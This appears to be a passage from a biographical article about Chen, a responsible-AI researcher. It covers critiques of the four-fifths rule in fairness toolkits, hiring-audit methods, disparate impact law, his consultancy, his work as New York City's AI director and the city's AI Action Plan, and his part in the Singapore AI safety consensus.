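| pymetrics Audit-AI | 21,159 | 4/5 test | Yes |
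| Salesforce Einstein | – | Disparate impact | Yes |
| FairPlay Mortgage Fairness Monitor | – | Adverse impact ratio | Yes |
| H2O.ai | – | Adverse impact ratio | Yes |

Some of the documentation went well beyond the guidelines. Aequitas applied the 80% threshold to other measures, such as false positive rates, and its documentation stated that a model within the range would pass its audit. Audit-AI's documentation described 80% as a legal requirement. FairPlay sold its tool for mortgage lending, although the federal fair lending regulations don't mention the rule in connection with disparate impact.

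Watkins and Chen worried that a company that passes the test will have less reason to find out why a disparity exists. Several toolkits even include a technique that alters the data until the ratio is acceptable.

The survey is good evidence that the rule was easy to find in these tools, but weaker evidence that people misused it. Fairlearn, which recommends no threshold, accounted for 58% of the downloads, and download counts don't show how people used the software. Watkins and Chen did find one data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, found none and used IBM's instead. They concede that they have no data on harm to communities. They also concede that Feldman and colleagues adopted the legal figure only for notational convenience, so the people who built the tools may bear more of the blame.

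### Better tests for hiring software

Manish Raghavan, a computer scientist at MIT, and Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University, cite the 2022 preprint and agree that the four-fifths rule isn't a legal test. They add that whether an employer passes depends on how selective it is. An employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of black applicants fails, while one that hires 90% and 73% passes, although the second gap affects far more people.

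Significance tests have a different weakness, which is that with enough data they detect trivial differences. In the example with 10,000 applicants per group, a gap between 50% and 48.5% would be significant at the 5% level. Raghavan and Kim think courts are right to weigh both the size of a gap and its significance, and they would keep comparing selection rates when a court examines past decisions. For audits before a system goes into use, they want companies to report more:

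- how accurately the model predicts the outcome it is meant to predict, such as how long an employee stays;
- how that accuracy differs between groups;
- whether people with the same score have the same outcomes on average, whatever their group.

A model that picks people at random would pass any comparison of selection rates but do badly on accuracy. The extra checks have to come before deployment because they require known outcomes, and an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. A developer's historical data usually has a similar gap, though, because it tends to cover people an employer hired.

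The outcomes may be biased. If managers have underrated women for years, a model can predict the managers' ratings accurately and reproduce the prejudice. Comparing selection rates can still expose the problem because those rates don't depend on the managers' ratings. This is a good reason to keep the older test alongside the new ones. Raghavan and Kim also warn that a company can choose flattering test data, for example by adding well-qualified applicants from a group that its model tends to reject. They therefore oppose giving legal immunity to companies that pass an audit.

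These measures can conflict, like the definitions of fairness that Chen had studied at JPMorgan. Companies can report all of them but must still decide which matters most.

A more recent dispute was about whether to measure bias across all jobs together or in each job separately. Pymetrics, the assessment company behind Audit-AI, had pooled applicants across all employers and jobs and found no problem. Fortune (2026) reported that a Stanford-led team analysed 1,746 positions separately. In 10.62% of them, the algorithm recommended black applicants at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most-recommended racial group. The percentage doesn't show how many of the gaps were statistically significant, and the ratio is unreliable for jobs with few applicants. But people apply for particular jobs, so testing each job is closer to what the law requires.

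### Whether algorithms help or hinder enforcement

In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (2026), the law professors Yunsieg Kim (not the Pauline Kim who wrote with Raghavan) and Jacob Eisler argue that algorithms make discrimination easier to prove, not harder as many legal scholars fear, mainly because an algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone and investigators can rerun it with different inputs. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected a class action against Wal-Mart because thousands of managers had made their own decisions and the plaintiffs couldn't identify a common practice. In 2025, by contrast, a federal court gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action against Workday, a maker of hiring software, and described its AI recommendation system as a "unified policy".

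Kim and Eisler aren't troubled that nobody can fully explain a neural network's reasoning. A plaintiff has to show what a practice does, and a manager's reasoning is no easier to inspect. An employer that can't explain its model will also struggle to prove that the business needs it. And a plaintiff can propose a concrete alternative, such as retraining the model without a suspect input, and measure the difference.

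Kim and Eisler blame the shortage of successful cases on missing information. Applicants often don't know that an algorithm assessed them, and they can't see how other groups fared. They would let testers submit fictitious applications, require companies to report outcomes by protected class, and give regulators a right to see aggregate results.

Kim and Eisler are persuasive about access to evidence, but they make the first stage of a case sound too easy when they describe it as running the model on a dataset and comparing the results for different groups. Watkins and Chen stress that the parties still have to settle on the relevant population, and Raghavan and Kim point out that a model may pass in New York and fail in Atlanta. Kim and Eisler also see a problem with remedies, because fixing a model may mean taking race into account, which the Supreme Court has become increasingly unwilling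 to allow.

Federal policy has also turned against disparate impact claims. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing agencies to give such claims low priority in employment and lending. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion on whether disparate impact liability in employment is constitutional. According to Kim and Eisler, the administration indicated in the opinion that it would no longer pursue these claims. Neither document repeals the employment statute, so applicants can still sue, and a later administration could reverse both. Illinois, by contrast, has banned uses of AI in employment that have a discriminatory effect. Federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule to ration their investigations, so the rule loses much of its original purpose when they withdraw. Their withdrawal also leaves more enforcement to private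 plaintiffs, who have the least access to data.

### Responsible AI LLC

Chen started Responsible AI LLC in September 2022 and was its sole owner and operator. He aimed it at regulated industries, namely finance, employment, education and healthcare. In the company's *About Responsible Artificial Intelligence LLC*, he offered to turn vague policies into working requirements, build prototypes and measure trade-offs between competing goals. He also offered audits, certification that a system complied with regulations, and expert testimony. He advertised his knowledge of how rules, and even racial categories, differ between jurisdictions.

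He defined responsible AI as systems whose makers and operators "take into account the needs of multiple stakeholders". He thought the task was to manage objectives that often conflict, which fits his earlier research on incompatible definitions of fairness. The more usual approach, he wrote, was to treat concerns such as fairness, privacy and security as a checklist to complete before launch. His definition is very broad, and it doesn't specify whose needs should prevail in a conflict, which is what a client would most want to know.

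The offer to certify compliance is in slight tension with the four-fifths paper, in which Chen and his co-authors insisted that nothing could replace legal expertise in establishing disparate impact. But a consultant could work with a client's lawyers, and the co-authors were criticizing certification based on a single ratio.

Chen described his clients only by type, as sovereign wealth funds, startups, larger companies, nonprofits and government agencies. Separately, Responsible AI LLC listed organisations that had sought his expertise, including the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, Japan's Financial Services Agency, Deutsche Bank and IBM. The list also includes many universities, so some entries may reflect talks or research collaborations rather than paid work. SCAI still listed him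 as the firm's owner in December 2023, the month before he joined New York City's government.

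## New York City government and AI safety, 2024 to 2026

New York's Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) oversees technology across the city government. In January 2023, Mayor Eric Adams's administration advertised for a director of AI and machine learning there, at a salary of $75,000 to $140,000. Chen started a year later, but the city didn't announce his hiring. About two months after he started, his name appeared in an OTI press release and City & State asked about the hire. Chen then wrote on X, "I can finally talk about my new job!" OTI's spokesman, Ray Legendre, said the agency had made the offer before a hiring freeze began in October 2023, but he didn't explain why the city hadn't announced the hire.

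Chen was the Adams administration's first AI director, but not the city's first. Neal Parikh had held a similar post under Mayor Bill de Blasio, whose administration published an AI strategy in 2021. Adams's officials suggested that the new job would have more influence because it was in a larger, centralised agency. The main duties in the job advertisement were advisory: helping agencies use AI responsibly, answering their questions about governing it, and providing expertise on citywide policy.

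OTI also had Chen manage the implementation of the city's AI Action Plan, a list of 37 actions that it had published on 16 October 2023, three months before he took over.

Two months into the job, Chen explained at the Council on Foreign Relations event why he had applied. ChatGPT was then 16 months old, and he thought AI was moving much faster than government could make policy. He worried that policymakers felt they had to do something without knowing what, because expertise was hard to find and quickly went out of date. He had worked on the risks and ethics of AI for years, and he saw the job as a chance "to put my money where my mouth is".

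### Views on AI in government

Chen spoke at the event in a personal capacity and said his views weren't necessarily the city's. He shared the stage with Joni Kletter, a former head of the city's Office of Administrative Trials and Hearings, which rules on disputed tickets from city agencies. Her experience is relevant to several of his arguments.

One of Chen's concerns was that organisations build a system or collect data for one purpose, find that it works and then use it for others. He thought this followed from the reason for automating, which is to do more with less. His example was Singapore, where the government collected contact-tracing data during the Covid-19 pandemic and investigators then used some of it to solve crimes. He expected that Americans would object to that. A reused system can also fail when nobody objects to the new purpose. For example, a recommender built to choose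 music may work poorly for choosing which benefits someone should apply for.

Reuse can also help people. Kletter described how the city used people's eligibility for food benefits to connect them with other services they might need, though she added that someone could use the same information to target poor people. Chen wanted organisations to ask whether each new use was appropriate, and didn't propose a general ban.

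Chen said that an organisation needs demographic data to test a system for bias, even if it keeps that data out of the system itself, a problem he had also studied in lending. His example was software that screens CVs. Deleting names doesn't hide an applicant's sex if the CV mentions the women's lacrosse team, and software can pick up signals too faint for a human reviewer to notice. Chen called this a difficult data management problem and offered no solution at the event. His encrypted test at JPMorgan had helped only where somebody in the organisation already held the data.

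He also argued that AI is valuable because it finds patterns people can't understand, which makes it hard to judge whether those patterns are fair. This is truer of some systems than others. According to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026), city offices used ChatGPT to draft emails and suggest social media posts, tasks that staff can easily do and check themselves. When a system's reasoning is obscure, the case for demographic data is stronger, because one can compare its results for men and women without understanding how it reached them.

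Working in government showed Chen a gap in his own field. Most research on auditing AI assumes that a company is testing a model it built, but cities usually buy their software, and sellers treat its workings as a trade secret. Chen gave military buyers as an exception, since they can force a supplier to let them inspect its software. A city has to rely on the seller's assurances and on a contract that lets it sue if they are false. Chen said he was still learning about that side of the work. New York's agencies also have their own technology staff and different needs, so one set of rules may not suit them all.

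A buyer may have little time for any of this, as Kletter's experience shows. She took over her agency the week before Covid-19 shut the city down, and had to move about 500 in-person hearings a day. Within a week she had hired CourtCall to run them remotely, under emergency rules that let her skip the normal bidding process. Her office held 100,000 remote hearings in the first year, and people no longer had to give up a day to contest a ticket. But she said nobody had considered at the time what might happen to the data. When she added that agencies often duplicated each other's purchases because they didn't know which suppliers the others were using, Chen replied, "No comment."

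Chen identified translation as a problem by reading the city's own paperwork. Local Law 30 of 2017 requires New York to provide services in ten languages besides English, and field staff also meet people who speak others, such as Somali. If the city used AI to pre-approve people for benefits, many applicants would need a language that the staff in charge couldn't read. Chen recalled that someone had ordered a Welsh translation for a road sign, received the translator's automatic out-of-office reply in Welsh, and printed it on the sign.

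Chen recognised that AI had nothing to do with that mistake. He thought questions about governing AI often reveal that an organisation never had any way of checking the work. He had seen a more careful approach at Capital One. When regulators wanted to know whether Spanish-speaking customers complained more than English-speaking ones, and why, the bank analysed its call-centre data to find out.

A city that checks its AI output has to keep up as the volume grows. Chen warned that a chatbot might replace call-centre staff and create new work for people checking that it doesn't give callers wrong information. He cited a recent Canadian case in which Air Canada had to honour a refund policy its chatbot had invented, despite arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Chen said that until people can sue an AI and make it pay tax, "we're babysitting this thing for a while".

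He asked whether governments could automate some of the checking too, much as he and Kurshan had proposed for banks in 2020. People could instead check a sample, but they might miss errors. If 1% of a system's answers are wrong, someone who reads 100 at random has a 37% chance of seeing no errors. Automated checks could cover every answer, but someone would then have to test the automated checker.

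### The AI Action Plan

The press release that revealed Chen's appointment in March 2024 was also the first update on the plan. OTI had published principles and definitions, along with preliminary guidance on generative AI. The city had also set up a steering committee and an advisory network of outsiders. Chen described the network at the Council on Foreign Relations as a way to hear from more of New York. Legendre called him "a key part" of the work over the previous two months, but didn't say what he had done.

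Later progress is harder to measure because the published figures conflict. In October 2024 an OTI executive, Alex Foard, told a hearing that the agency had completed 31 of the 37 actions, according to the New York City Council (2024). A year later, in its *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025), OTI marked only 27 as complete:

| Part of the plan | Complete | In progress | To come |
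|---|---|---|---|
| Governance framework | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| External relationships | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Public engagement | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Knowledge and skills in government | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Support for AI projects | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Buying AI | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Updating the plan and reporting | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 8 | 2 |

Foard was probably including actions that OTI had started but not finished. The agency's headline figure for 2025, 35 out of 37, also included both finished and unfinished actions. It is also unclear whether the original target was for starting or finishing actions. According to Government Technology's *NYC Reveals Progress Guidance on Generative AI*, the city expected to complete at least 27 actions by October 2024. If so, it was up to a year late. But at least one of the plan's deadlines was for starting work. In 2025 OTI gave itself 24 months to "initiate" standards for buying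 AI.

The total of 27 also makes the plan look more advanced than it was. Five of the completed actions were to "explore" something, such as new contracts or partnerships, and many others involved setting up a committee or publishing a document. The unfinished actions included a process for assessing the risks of AI projects, monitoring of tools already in use, and the purchasing standards. These three would do the most to address the problems Chen had described in 2024. But OTI had drafted a risk assessment policy and tried it on several agency projects, and it planned to publish guidance on machine translation within a year. Chen may have contributed to any of this work, but OTI didn't name him in the progress report.

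In 2023 the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, criticised New York City's "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI, after an audit covering January 2019 to November 2022, before Chen arrived. In a follow-up published on 27 August 2026, the auditors found that by April 2026 OTI had only partially implemented each of their three earlier recommendations, the trade publication Smart Cities Dive reported. The risk assessment process was still in development, and OTI had yet to set requirements for approving AI tools, define acceptable uses, or establish procedures for checking data quality and monitoring accuracy and bias.

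According to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the auditors credited the city with progress on definitions, guidance and its steering committee, but were concerned that so much remained voluntary. Agencies could choose whether to have a risk assessment, and OTI relied on them to report their own AI tools. The city still had no complete inventory of those tools and no formal process for public complaints.

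OTI replied that agencies had reported a record number of tools that March. Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) puts the count at 86 tools at 19 agencies for 2025, up from 31 at 11 in 2022. This doesn't answer the auditors, because a higher count could mean better reporting or just more AI, and it can't show how many tools agencies left out. The reporting law also covers only tools that make or support decisions affecting the public, so even perfect compliance might not produce a full inventory.

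OTI opposed new oversight legislation at the October 2024 hearing, but the City Council wanted a stronger system and in 2025 passed a group of laws known as the GUARD Act. The laws require a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess agencies' tools, handle complaints from the public and set mandatory standards on privacy, fairness and transparency. The office was due by June 2026. The city budgeted $1.4 million for six employees, but by late August it had announced nothing about the office's work.

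This record provides little basis for judging Chen. He held a largely advisory post and managed a plan that someone else had set, and the auditors' cutoff fell about four months into a new mayor's term.

### The Singapore conferences

Chen's links to AI safety research, the study of how to make AI systems reliable and keep them under control, come from two conferences in Singapore. He attended the first Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) in December 2023, when he already had the offer from New York. Over three days, the delegates wrote 12 questions about developing and using AI, which Singapore's government hoped would "help drive the global AI agenda" (Ministry of Communications and Information, *Global Experts Identify Critical Questions of AI Development & Deployment at SCAI*, 2023).

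The Singapore Conference on AI's *List of SCAI Questions* (2023) ranges from education to disinformation. One question was how to reduce catastrophic risks from AI when experts disagree about how severe and likely they are, and another was how to establish methods for safety evaluation. The question closest to Chen's new job was how organisations that adopt AI can evaluate it and apply it for social good. The organisers didn't say who wrote which question. The conference's *The SCAI Questions* (2023) notes that the questions don't necessarily represent any participant's views.

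The 2025 conference, on 26 April, was devoted to AI safety and led to a longer document. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, set out priorities for technical research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many different tasks. They left out research on AI policy. They sorted the work into three areas:

- Risk assessment covers ways to measure how harmful a system might be, including audits, tests for dangerous capabilities and forecasts of its effects on society.
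- Development covers how to specify what a system should do, build it accordingly and verify that it meets the specification.
- Control covers how to monitor systems after release and intervene when they go wrong, and how to help society adapt.

They also looked for research that competitors would have reason to share, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety.

Some of this overlaps with Chen's work. Song and colleagues wanted secure facilities where outsiders could test a model thoroughly without being able to steal it. Such facilities might eventually help with a problem he has complained about, that cities buy systems they can't inspect. Song and colleagues also warned that standard tests fail to capture the complexity of real use. But much of the document is about matters far from his papers on lending and hiring, such as the risk that people lose control of a highly capable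 system.

His place on the contributor list is weak evidence of his views on those matters. An eight-member planning committee wrote the first draft, drawing on the International AI Safety Report and other published research agendas. The organisers sent it to all participants and revised it over several rounds of comments. They didn't record what each person suggested or whether everyone agreed with the result, and they stated that contributors took part as individuals and didn't necessarily speak for their employers. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Participants of SCAI 2025* (2025) has 111 entries. Chen's fellow contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism about advanced AI, as well as Rumman Chowdhury, the founder of Parity.

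The 2026 edition (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) followed a second meeting on AI safety in May of that year. It added society's resilience to AI failures as a fourth research area, along with a companion report on AI agents. Chen isn't among the contributors, but many others from 2025 are missing too, so his absence is weak evidence about his interests or his job.

### Present role

The last dated record of Chen's title is from the 2025 conference, where SCAI listed him on 26 April as "Director of AI/ML" at OTI. Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026, and Chen's position under his administration is unconfirmed.

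Lisa Gelobter became chief technology officer and head of OTI in February 2026, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Announces Key Appointments to Three City Agencies and Offices* (2026). Matt Fraser had held the job throughout Adams's term. City Hall also hired Rashida Richardson, a civil rights lawyer who studies AI, as a senior adviser on technology, according to City & State's *City Hall hires expert on AI and privacy* (2026). City & State's later coverage of AI under Mamdani doesn't mention Chen or identify who now directs AI at OTI.
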